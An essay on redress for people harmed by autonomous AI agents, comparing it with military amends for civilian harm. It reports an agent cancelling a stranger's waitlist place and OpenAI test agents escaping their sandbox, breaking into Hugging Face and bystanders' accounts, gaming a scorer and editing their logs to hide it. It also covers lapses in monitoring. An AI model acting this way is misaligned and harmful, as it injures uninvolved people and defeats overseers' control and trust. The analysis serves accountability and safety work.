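# Redress and Harm Tracking for Damage Caused by Autonomous AI Agents

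## AI agents, the people they can harm, and what redress means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or code, with little or no human approval of each step. Some of those actions harm people who never agreed to deal with the agent or with anyone behind it. Redress is whatever information, acknowledgement, repair or payment those people then receive. The problem is new to the companies and individuals who run agents, but militaries have faced an older form of it for decades when they unintentionally harmed civilians.

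### A place on a waiting list

In April 2026 a Melbourne man, Andrew Bird, asked an AI agent to book him into an exercise class that often filled up. The ABC, Australia's national broadcaster, made the episode public in August. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report, Bird was using OpenClaw, a program that connects an AI model to a person's accounts and takes tasks over WhatsApp. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for a class, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had cancelled the entry of the person in first place, so he was now third.

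The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives the fullest account of the mechanism. The booking system had an API, an interface through which other programs send it requests. The API checked that a program was acting for the right customer when it made a booking or joined a waiting list, but not when it cancelled either. The agent could therefore delete a stranger's place, but when Bird told it to undo the change, the API rejected the request. The stranger would have to rejoin at the back of the queue. Bird then had the agent report the flaw to the company that supplied the booking software.

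Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes the stranger as bumped from the class, but they lost first place on a waiting list, which might not have led to a place in the class. Reports also disagree on the order of events, which matters more for blame. The Next Web, following the ABC, reports that the agent made the cancellation while testing what it could do, before Bird asked about the waiting list. In the account that SigmaLive carried, and in Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), Bird asked first.

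It may be impossible to settle this now. The story rests on Bird's own account and the messages that the ABC quoted. He declined a BBC interview and has deleted the blog post he wrote at the time. Some readers doubted him from the start because his employer sells AI products, as Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* noted. The software company would not discuss security matters with the ABC, and Anthropic did not reply. So the case is better as an illustration than as evidence of how often such things happen. The stakes were tiny, but the case is useful because the harm was simple and, as far as anyone has reported, nobody put it right.

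### Who stands where

AI agents take actions themselves, whereas a chatbot's text usually has no effect until a person acts on it. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a group of the country's lawyers, identifies three features that set agents apart: autonomy between the instruction and the outcome, the ability to break a goal into steps and change plan when one fails, and the use of tools that change things in other systems. All three appear in the Melbourne case, where Bird named a goal, the agent chose the steps, and one step altered a stranger's booking.

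The developer is the organisation that trains the model an agent runs on, here Anthropic. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent to work, and the user gives it a task. In a business, the deployer and user are often different (an airline deploys a service agent, a passenger types a request), but Bird was both. The third party is someone the agent harms who has no contract with its developer or deployer, here the person at the head of the queue. IMDA also counts the firms that supply tools, platforms and finished agent software. The Melbourne case also involved OpenClaw, which Anthropic does not make, and the supplier of the faulty booking system.

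Contracts can settle which of these actors bears a loss, but they do little for third parties, because ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The person on the waiting list presumably had an agreement with the gym, but they had none with Bird or Anthropic. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer interviewed by the ABC, named the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the vulnerable system as possible defendants. Delaney said liability would depend on what the user authorised, what risks anyone could reasonably have anticipated, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce. Delaney called this an unknown area of Australian law.

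All of that assumes a claimant, and there was none. Bird had at least the part of the agent trace (the stored record of an agent's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results) that reached him by WhatsApp. He knew what had happened but not to whom, because the agent gave him only a user ID, a long string of letters and digits. The software company had an email about a security flaw and could presumably have matched the ID to a name. The person who lost their place saw that it had gone, if they looked, but had no reason to suspect an AI agent, because a glitch or a mistaken tap would look the same. Even a technology company can be slow to work this out. Hugging Face took days to detect an intrusion in July 2026, and *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that OpenAI took longer still to realise that its own agents were behind it.

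The law may not fill the gap. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in North Carolina and elsewhere, found no rule in force that would give the claimant it discusses an AI-specific right to learn that AI was used, challenge its role or have an error corrected. The finding covers only the rules the study collected, and general consumer or privacy law might still help. But a right to ask whether AI was used would be of limited use to people who have no reason to suspect it.

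### Recording, acknowledging, compensating

Redress involves three tasks, each of which depends on the one before. The first is to record what happened, to whom, and through whose agent. The second is to acknowledge the harm to the person who suffered it. The third is to compensate that person, by restoring what they lost or by paying for it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), which examines redress along the chain of firms that build and use AI systems, leaves recognition of the harm out of its list of remedies because it treats recognition as a precondition for any remedy.

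The waiting-list case is recorded in a public monitor of AI incidents run by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. An incident is an event in which an agent caused harm. A near miss is an event in which it could have caused harm but did not, as would have happened here if the API had refused the cancellation. The entry, OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), consists largely of AI-generated text. It classes the event as harm to communities, through unfair access to gym classes, and lists the affected groups as consumers and business. This may help a researcher count incidents, but nobody could use it to find the one person who lost something. Harm tracking, the continuing collection and checking of reports of harm whether or not anyone did wrong, needs a record tied to a person.

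Without that record, it was hard to acknowledge the harm to the person removed. Bird seems to have regretted what happened, but he had only their user ID. The email he approved was about the vulnerability, and The Next Web found no sign that anyone had contacted the person. A day after the ABC's story, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency that advises the public on cyber security, published a warning based on it (ASD, 2026). The advice was for people who use agents, organisations that offer online services, and those that write software, and it did not address the person removed.

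Restoring the person to the top of the list, or giving them a free class if the session had already run, would have compensated them at almost no cost. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* proposes two conditions for a remedy: the necessary actors must agree to it or come under enough pressure to accept it, and it must be physically, technically and legally possible. Bird agreed at once but had no way to make the repair. The software company very likely could have made it, but no report mentions that anyone asked.

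Few recorded AI incidents lead to compensation. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), which catalogued responses to AI incidents of all kinds, found compensation in 65 of them, about 6 percent, and AI companies paid in 53 of those. The share among all harms could well be lower, since few people receive money for a harm that nobody has recorded, though private settlements missing from databases would raise it.

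### Why compare agents with armies

The harm from an airstrike is far graver than the harm in a gym queue, but the two problems have a similar structure. An armed force in a modern conflict often harms people it did not intend to harm. It may do so from far away, with few or no personnel on the ground, and the victims are strangers to it. In many cases it has broken no law, because international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, tolerates some harm to civilians. States generally accept no legal duty to compensate for that harm.

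Agents may produce a civilian version of that last situation. The lawyers IMDA convened worried about cases where every firm and user had taken the relevant safeguards, but the agent still caused harm in a way nobody foresaw. If that type of harm was unforeseeable, the law may hold no one liable, leaving the victim to bear the loss. Some of the lawyers replied that everyone already knows agents are unpredictable, so anyone who builds or deploys one has in effect foreseen trouble and accepted the risk. Courts have not yet chosen between these positions.

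Harm caused by AI agents most closely resembles civilian harm in armed conflict in the problem of evidence. Simmons (2022), in *Amends and Reparations for Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, a brief for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, observes that militaries usually check an allegation of harm against their own documentation and often provide amends only if the two match. If a military never documented the harm, the process cannot go further. A person harmed by an agent is in much the same position, because the trace that would prove the claim belongs to the deployer or the developer. Attribution poses a similar problem. Simmons notes that when several countries fly missions over one area, civilians may have to work out whose forces hit them before they can ask for amends. A third party harmed by an agent may likewise have to work out which of several companies is responsible.

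One limit of the comparison is that a company cannot answer a lawsuit by pointing to combat. It is still useful because militaries have already tried compensating civilians at some scale, and anyone designing redress for AI agents can study what went wrong. Coalition forces spent more than $50 million on condolence payments to Afghan and Iraqi civilians, according to Gregory (2020), in *The Costs of War*, and critics called the sums arbitrary, inconsistent and low. The Lieber Institute's *Compensation for Bereaved Families During Armed Conflict*, which draws on the Troubles in Northern Ireland, argues that a process without transparency and fairness creates new grievances and deepens distrust of the state.

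### Amends, ex gratia payments and reparation

Military practice also supplies a vocabulary. Amends are recognition and help given to a harmed person without any finding that the act was unlawful. They can include an apology, an explanation, repairs to property or help with a livelihood, and Simmons treats acknowledgement of the harm as the minimum. An ex gratia payment is one form of amends: money given voluntarily, without admitting a legal duty to pay. Condolence and solatia payments are military kinds of it. Reparation is what is legally owed for an unlawful act, and it aims much higher. In international law it should, as far as possible, recreate the situation that would have existed had the violation never happened, whereas amends usually make no attempt at full compensation. (Writers on AI sometimes use "reparation" for any compensation at all, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*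 does.)

The gym would have made amends if it had written to the person on the waiting list, explained what had happened and offered a free class. It would have been reparation, in the sense used here, if a court had found that the software company broke a legal duty by leaving cancellations unchecked and had ordered it to pay for the loss.

The distinction between amends and reparation may mean little at first to the person harmed, who needs help either way and often cannot tell whether the act was lawful. It matters later. Amends have the great advantage of arriving quickly, before anyone has established fault, but they can also take the place of an investigation. Simmons reports the criticism that some payments are "blood money" meant to keep an allegation from reaching a more serious forum, and the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Compliance Symposium* describes a historic practice of using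 compensation to avoid legal scrutiny and manage public perceptions. Simmons answers that amends and reparation are compatible as long as accepting amends never rules out reparation and the state investigates any suspected violation, whether or not it has already paid. Agent cases will need a similar rule, because in many of them, as in Melbourne, nobody will know at first whether anyone broke the law.

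### Three views of what is owed

One view is that organisations running agents should copy the better military practice of acknowledging harm promptly and paying amends without waiting for a finding of fault. A second is that redress should come through liability that courts can enforce, either for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, or under strict liability, which applies however careful the defendant was. A third favours no-fault compensation, in which a fund or insurer pays on proof of the harm and its cause, without proof of blame. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls liability the stick and no-fault compensation the net. Its carrot is immunity from liability for companies that accept outside audits and disclose their practices, which could produce better records but would leave the harmed person with nobody to sue.

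Each view depends on conditions that may not hold. Voluntary amends require an organisation to count harm that often nobody else can see, and to keep paying after public attention has moved elsewhere. Liability requires a claimant who knows whom to sue, can get the evidence, and has lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile, which excludes losses as small as a place in a queue. A no-fault fund avoids disputes over blame but still needs proof that an agent caused the loss, contributors, and a way to set payments. The sharpest disagreement is over whether an apology with a modest payment repairs something for the recipient or mostly lets the organisation avoid answering for what its agent did.

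## What people harmed by AI agents received in 2026

The best-documented harm that AI agents did to outsiders in 2026 was the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was far better placed to seek redress than the stranger on the Melbourne waiting list, because it had a security team, a large following and a chief executive who could get a meeting with the company responsible. What it received is probably close to the most that a victim could have hoped for that year. The same agents also used other people's accounts and software, but far less is publicly known about those people.

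### The intrusion as Hugging Face saw it

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, agents running on those models left their test environment and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, since it had trained the models and was running the agents. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) gives Hugging Face's dates for the attack as 9 to 13 July. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August puts the break-in to Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users, between 11 and 13 July. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* describes an earlier stage, when the agents were working their way through other parties' systems. Hugging Face counts this stage as part of the attack, which probably explains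 the different dates.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using a monitoring system in which an AI model separates real threats from routine alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company could not name the model or the organisation running it. By that date, Hugging Face had fixed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

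Hugging Face had also struggled to work out what the agents had done. Its investigators tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the models blocked the requests because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours. It says such work would usually take days. A victim without the hardware or staff to do this might have had no usable record of the attack.

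### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. It did not yet know that the agents were its own.

An alert two days later led OpenAI to the answer indirectly. Its monitoring had detected agents interfering with its internal research systems, which OpenAI describes as a separate incident from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. On 20 July, staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the account where the agents kept the files. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

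OpenAI identified itself as the operator of the agents partly by luck. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone that weekend, the identification might have taken much longer, although Hugging Face already had the server name and could perhaps have traced it. The identification also required records from both companies. Hugging Face's logs showed what the intruder did but not who was running it, while OpenAI had the agent traces but had not connected them with an outside victim.

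In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI (2026) gave its own detection more credit. It acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack, but it also wrote, directly after describing the break-in to Hugging Face's servers, that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The August report shows that OpenAI's team made this discovery about a week after the break-in ended and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

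OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents in the same cyberattack test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. It also concedes that the company was not running its monitors of agents' written reasoning on these tests, although it used them widely elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

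Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was less forgiving on this point than on most others. In *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026), he calls analysing agents' logs and traces "101 of agent monitoring" and wonders why the leading developers don't do it.

### Admission without an apology

OpenAI said publicly that it suspected its own agents about a day after it began to suspect them. This quick disclosure spared Hugging Face the work of proving who was responsible. But the announcement's headline presented it as news of the two companies partnering to address a security incident, and the text included a friendly quotation from Delangue. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher interviewed for Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

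OpenAI went further in its August post, writing that its models' behaviour "fell well short of where we want to be" and that the incident "should never have occurred". Neither post explicitly apologises to Hugging Face, the victim, though OpenAI may have done so in private. Hugging Face publicly apologised to its own users for any disruption.

On the day of the announcement, Delangue said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It was unclear then whether Hugging Face would withdraw its report to law enforcement. Ten days later, he was still calling the attack a crime. Hutchins doubted that it was clearly a crime, because a hacking offence normally requires someone to have broken in knowingly, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face.

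### What Hugging Face asked for

Delangue met OpenAI executives and on 25 July published his requests, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). He asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces so that researchers everywhere could study them, and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face users build defences against such attacks.

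Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power for defenders in general, to reduce a risk that OpenAI had shown to be real. Nothing in the reported request tied that amount to Hugging Face's own losses, such as staff time and forensic work, so it was not a request for damages. It was closer to asking for a contribution to public safety than for payment of a debt.

Whether OpenAI owed the $100 million depended partly on what caused the accident. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* gives two possible explanations. If the agents had escaped by themselves, the whole field had a new problem and needed new tools. If OpenAI's engineers had set up the test badly, as some security researchers suspected, the company had made a mistake and owed an apology rather than a fund. The second explanation is a fair objection to the $100 million but a weak one to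 redress in general, because Hugging Face had to rebuild the same machines either way, and a careless mistake would normally strengthen a victim's claim to compensation.

The Next Web also gives two reasons for OpenAI to refuse. Full traces would show competitors how its models behave with their safeguards off, and a payment of $100 million would set a price for a kind of accident that was likely to recur. Redacting the traces could have eased some of the first concern, and according to Forlini, Delangue asked for redacted traces. The concern about precedent is harder to answer, and it would discourage any company from being the first to pay generously.

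Delangue had little to bargain with except publicity. *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026) reports that he described "good conversations" with OpenAI in a CNN interview on 31 July. Asked about legal action if OpenAI did not pay, he said that Hugging Face did not want to sue, and that as a startup of about 200 people it did not necessarily have the legal resources or the will. The will may have mattered more than the resources. By November, Nvidia was due to buy the company for $12.93 billion, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026), and a company worth that much can usually afford legal action. But OpenAI was a customer, and Delangue had regarded it as a good partner even before the attack.

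Because of that relationship, Hugging Face was not strictly a third party. Its dealings with the company whose agents harmed it had nothing to do with those agents, but they gave the two companies a reason to stay on good terms. Most strangers harmed by a company's agents would not have that reason or the same access to the company.

### What OpenAI gave

OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and contributed to its published account of the attack. It also admitted Hugging Face to its "trusted access" programme, which lets vetted security teams use its models with fewer of the restrictions that had held up the investigation. This help was useful and addressed a real complaint, but it required little of OpenAI. As redress, Hugging Face received a place in a programme it could probably have joined anyway, since OpenAI invited other defenders to apply in the same announcement.

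Delangue had asked for a release of the traces that any researcher could examine. OpenAI partly met this request by giving about 1,300 agent transcripts, with the agents' unedited reasoning, to METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. They published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes METR calling this an excellent precedent for independent investigation. However, OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings of May and June. OpenAI's own report also omits the instructions it gave the agents.

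Even this limited access changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to find answers to their test. METR and Redwood, who counted about 700 participating agents, found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and some altered their own activity logs to hide the cheating. OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer did not run the check the agents were guarding against, so the effort could not have raised their scores. Hugging Face could hardly have learned any of this from its own logs. A victim who wants to know why something happened needs the deployer's traces, or at least someone independent to read them.

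OpenAI had not agreed to the $100 million by 27 July. In its post of 26 August, it described what it was changing in response to the attack, including a pause in some of its training, but mentioned neither computing power for Hugging Face nor any payment. It is unclear whether OpenAI committed to either between then and December. Novak reports that Delangue, in his CNN interview, also called for legal frameworks that keep such attacks illegal and hold the companies behind them accountable.

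### The users and bystanders

On 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, the strings of characters that let programs into an account, and to check for recent activity. It gave an address for questions and promised to contact affected parties directly. Most users suffered no further harm. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets, and after further investigation it found that the agents had reached customer data in only five datasets, which contained solutions to security tests.

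The small number may understate what the owners of that material lost. Test solutions lose much of their value once they get out, and money would not easily restore it. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that, during the attack, its models had also entered the accounts of people who had no part in the test. The models got into four accounts on four other services, using login details already exposed online. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the services, and it would then be up to the services whether to tell the account holders.

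One bystander was a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. The customer had put an application online without a password, and the agents took it over as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's platform was not compromised (reproduced in Willison 2026). Hugging Face then amended its account of the attack, published two days earlier, to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal.

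That correction was a modest form of redress, and Modal got it because it had a reputation to protect and a way of being heard. The customer got a public description of their mistake. They might also have been billed for computing time they had not used, or suspected of an attack that appeared to come from them, but nobody has reported either. In the section of its technical report on its response, OpenAI describes how the agents used this application and the storage account on the other service, which it does not name. OpenAI says neither platform suffered wider damage and mentions no remedy for either user.

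Both users contributed to what happened, because one had left an application open and the other's login was exposed online. A court might therefore reduce what they could recover. But their contribution does not justify leaving them uninformed, and telling them would also have helped them fix the problem.

Software suppliers fared better. OpenAI told JFrog, whose software it was using, about the flaws its agents had found and helped test the repairs. Andrew Bird had his agent write to the gym's software company but could not reach the person who lost their place. Computer security has an established routine for reporting flaws to suppliers, with known addresses and expectations on both sides, but no such routine exists for telling a stranger that an agent has used their account.

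### Anthropic, Meta and PocketOS

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to audit its records of old runs, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had found three intrusions. Here the developer made the discovery itself, but only in hindsight, which reflects well on the audit and poorly on whatever monitoring Anthropic had relied on until then. Meta also made a disclosure, and a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot was involved in a similar episode.

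Public disclosures like these help other companies see the risk, but they are less useful to the people whose systems the agents entered. Those people also need to know that they were affected, what the agents saw or changed, and whom to ask about it.

The PocketOS case of April 2026 was different because the agent deleted a database belonging to its own user, not a third party. A user in that position knows about the loss and which agent caused it, can often read at least part of the trace, and has agreements with the companies that supplied the tools. Those agreements may limit what the user can recover, and a supplier can reply that the user gave the agent too much access, but the user has somebody to complain to right away. People whose records were in a deleted database would be worse off, since they would depend on the user to tell them.

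The payments by AI companies counted in *What Comes After Harm?* are not evidence that companies pay strangers whom their agents have harmed. One reason is that a company can quickly refund a customer's subscription fee without deciding who was to blame. A stranger has paid no fee, so any payment has to start from an estimate of the loss.

### The people nobody told

In each of these cases, whoever discovered the harm had records or an obvious loss. Hugging Face had its logs, Anthropic had its old runs, PocketOS had a missing database, and Bird's agent told him what it had done. The harm to the Modal customer and the other account holders is publicly known only because larger organisations came across it while investigating something else.

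An episode from May suggests that people harmed by AI agents can easily go unnoticed. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in unrelated research found six exposed access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users on 26 May and used them to create a file repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack. It disclosed the episode three months later, in the report it wrote because of that attack, and the passage does not mention any contact with the users. OpenAI had also found a few accounts that its models had entered during other tests.

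The known cases therefore heavily overrepresent victims who could detect an intrusion themselves and incidents large enough to prompt an investigation. They cannot show how often agents harm people, or what share of those people receive anything. The holders of the six tokens may have noticed a repository they did not create, or replaced their tokens in July on Hugging Face's general advice, without learning that an AI agent had used the tokens.

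## The case for paying amends without admitting fault, as militaries do

The fullest argument for making amends before anyone establishes fault comes from people who study civilian deaths in war. They include the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), which the humanitarian Marla Ruzicka founded in 2003 to campaign for civilians harmed in Afghanistan and Iraq.

CIVIC starts from the needs of the person harmed. In its brief, Simmons argues that a family that has lost its main earner needs help quickly and with little paperwork. The family may also need to know how the person died.

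None of this shows that the state owes the help. *State Amends for Lawful Harm Doing* (Murphy, Robbennolt and Wexler, 2017) addresses that harder question, starting with objections to its own position. A student who wins a college place owes nothing to the applicant who missed out, even though the student caused the applicant's loss. If a state also acted permissibly, it is unclear why it should owe more. The usual reasons for responding to wrongdoing don't apply either, because there is no offence to condemn and no offender to deter.

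### Why a lawful harm might still need an answer

Murphy and colleagues reply in part that a state injures civilians a second time if it harms them and then ignores them, much as a driver does if she hits someone and drives away. She may not have been careless, but leaving is still wrong. It insults the injured person, even if the collision did not, because it treats them as someone she was free to hurt.

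Supporters of amends also appeal to fairness. An attacking force puts civilians who live near a target in grave danger, although they pose no danger to it and may not share its aims. If it offers nothing afterwards, those civilians bear losses that its operation caused. The law already recognises this idea in places. A government must pay for land it takes for public use, even though the taking is lawful, and many American states compensate people they wrongly convicted, even if officials followed every rule.

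Amends may also help those who did the harm. People who blamelessly hurt someone often feel what philosophers call agent regret (the "agent" here is the person who acted), and making amends gives them a way to act on it. Murphy and colleagues add that a force that has to account for each death is more likely to ask whether it could have reached its goal without killing anyone.

The hit-and-run argument seems the most persuasive of these, but it has little to do with money. The driver's duty is to stop, admit that she hit someone and get help. The fairness argument seems to justify paying for the whole loss, whereas military payments are deliberately small.

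Murphy and colleagues ask for considerably more than militaries have normally given. They want a state to do four things: acknowledge that its actions caused the harm, recognise the loss in a way that means something in the victim's culture, investigate and share the findings, and change its practice. The United States came close to this in 2015, after one of its drone strikes in Pakistan accidentally killed two hostages, an American and an Italian. *Designing Amends for Lawful Civilian Casualties*, by Wexler and Robbennolt, recounts that President Obama made the strike public, took responsibility, apologised, ordered a review and compensated the families. The families of local civilians killed in Iraq and Afghanistan rarely received anything similar. They often got a small payment, but usually no direct acknowledgement that American forces had caused the death.

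### How the United States came to pay

Civilians harmed by American forces abroad can rarely sue. The statute that allows injury claims against the US government excludes claims that arise in foreign countries or from combat, and American courts often decline to consider such cases. That leaves the payment schemes that Congress and the armed forces have built up since 1942.

The oldest of these military payment schemes is the Foreign Claims Act. It covers ordinary accidents, such as when a soldier driving carelessly on official business injures a French civilian. A commission of one or more officers or civilian employees investigates, applies local law (at least in principle) and can award up to $100,000. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the claimant has two years to apply and must normally accept the money "in full satisfaction", which closes the matter.

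The Act also contains the combat exclusion, which bars claims that result directly or indirectly from an act of US forces in combat. It makes a narrow exception for accidents involving aircraft on their way to or from a combat mission. A family might therefore recover damages if a bomb fell from a faulty rack on the way to the target, but not if the crew dropped it on the wrong house.

Even outside combat, the Act pays only if someone acted negligently or wrongfully. In South Korea, an American military vehicle ran over two schoolgirls during a peacetime exercise. Wexler and Robbennolt think a claim would probably have failed because a criminal court had found the driver not at fault. Large protests followed the accident, partly because the apology was slow. US forces in Korea then adopted a policy of apologising first and working out the details later. Soldiers from the division responsible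 also helped the girls' families with their planting every year.

Solatia payments fill part of the gap the Act leaves. They express sympathy in places where such payments are customary, and army regulations list Japan, South Korea, Thailand and Micronesia as such places. In a history of American amends written for CIVIC, Hunke explains that commanders could also make them in Iraq from 2003 and in Afghanistan from 2005, using their units' operating funds. Condolence payments had nearly the same purpose but came from a programme Congress had set up for urgent relief and reconstruction. From 2014, annual spending laws added another payment authority that overlapped with both.

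Congress simplified this in Section 1213 of its defence act for 2020, which allows up to $3 million a year for ex gratia payments anywhere in the world. The section is the only authority for such payments when American forces cause harm by using force, and it also covers harm by coalition partners. It requires the Pentagon to report its payments to Congress every quarter or explain why it made none, according to Just Security's *Congress Expands Oversight of U.S. Payments for Civilian Deaths*. The authority was originally due to expire at the end of 2022, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *U.S. National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020*, but the Pentagon was still relying on an amended version in December 2023.

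The Department of Defense followed with detailed rules in June 2020, in its *Interim Regulations for Condolence or Sympathy Payments to Friendly Civilians*. A payment can express condolence, sympathy or goodwill, but it cannot compensate for the loss or try to restore the family's earlier situation. Whoever hands over the money must make that clear. A commander may give an object instead of money only where money would be culturally inappropriate, and the object could cost no more than $415 when the rules came out.

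### From allegation to payment

Suppose an American airstrike kills a man in a town where the United States has no troops, and his sister reports it. Her report has to reach a civilian harm assessment cell, a team at a military command that collects such reports. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), a Department of Defense instruction to all US forces, lets the cell accept information from charities, journalists and the public as well as from its own units. The cell needs the date, time and place, and some indication that US forces were responsible. In Iraq and Afghanistan, soldiers sometimes left cards explaining how to claim, but many families had to take their claims to a military office, which could be impossible for people without money or a safe route.

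The cell, or another unit that took no part in the strike, then compares her report with records of American operations. If the reviewers find no operation that could have caused the death, they can recommend closing the case, so a missing military record might defeat her claim. A small mistake in her report should not, because the reviewers must search reasonably widely around the time and place she gave.

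If a strike matches, the cell assesses whether US forces more likely than not caused the death. This standard replaced the older credibility assessment, and the Pentagon now discourages its staff from calling reports "credible" or "non-credible". To find for the sister, the cell needs only a reason to believe US forces killed her brother, and no stronger reason to believe they did not. She does not need imagery or proof beyond doubt. A commander or a delegate approves the finding, and the cell must reopen the case if new information could change it.

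The sister is entitled to nothing, even if the finding is in her favour. A commander decides whether, when and how to respond, and under the Department of Defense's interim rules must take legal advice before offering money. The commander must also try in good faith to establish that she is "friendly to the United States". The commander also considers the aims of the mission, whether an American representative could meet her safely, and whether the payment would help win local support. In a town without American troops, the last two considerations are likely to count against her.

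An authorised commander can approve up to $5,000 for each person killed or injured, and larger sums need approval from higher up. A paying agent, who must be someone other than the approver, then delivers the money. The command must record whether the recipient accepted the payment and, if not, why.

The offer should normally come within 90 days of the strike, which leaves little time for an investigation. The 2023 instruction lets commanders respond before an assessment is finished. But it creates no enforceable right, and neither document provides an appeal, so claims can stall. When the Pentagon published the instruction, the advocate Joanna Naples-Mitchell was representing 21 Iraqi families still waiting for condolence payments, according to InterAction's *Defense Department Releases First-Ever Policy on Civilian Harm Mitigation*.

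### From winning support to helping victims

The payments' earlier purpose explains the test of friendliness. In a counterinsurgency, an army competes with armed groups for the support of the population, and a family or village may turn against the army if nobody answers for a death. The interim rules therefore make friendly relations with local people the main goal of a payment.

That goal gives commanders little reason to pay people whose goodwill they will never need. Simmons makes this point about remote air campaigns, where few or no personnel are on the ground to benefit from goodwill. The payments for 2019 fit this criticism. InterAction's *Making Amends for Civilian Harm* reports that of 407 ex gratia payments to foreign civilians, 401 went to Afghans and six to Iraqis. None went to Syrians, although the United States acknowledged killing civilians in Syria that year too. Families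 in Syria may also have been harder to reach, so the figures do not prove the motive.

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* changed the stated purpose of responses to civilian harm in August 2022. Under its Objective 8, a response should express condolences and help with the direct effects of the harm. The 2023 instruction adopted this purpose as policy and gave commanders several options: public or private acknowledgement, condolence payments, medical care, repairs to buildings, removal of unexploded weapons, and local memorials or commemorative events. Where practicable, commanders should consult the people affected before choosing. If they cannot respond to each person, they can respond to the community as a whole.

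Hunke reports that some families refused condolence payments because the amount seemed insulting, and others because they objected to putting any price on their loss. Officers might have avoided both mistakes by first asking each family what it wanted, and might have learned that the families mainly wanted an account of what happened.

The new policy promised more than existing law authorised. The instruction creates no new spending powers, and in it the Pentagon concedes that the authority to repair buildings is likely to be limited. The action plan called for new regulations to replace or supplement the interim ones, but an undated Pentagon web page, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response*, lists the interim regulation alongside the plan and the instruction. This suggests that commanders may still have to apply the old test when they pay. The Pentagon has since cut the programme, so the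 instruction is now more useful as an example of how a system might work than as a guide to what civilians can expect.

### What an agent deployer could copy

A company that runs AI agents could adopt much of this procedure without the friendliness test. It would need a public contact point that accepts reports from people who have no account with the company. Staff would search the agent traces from around the reported time and decide whether an agent more likely than not caused the harm. They should not belong to the team that ran the agent.

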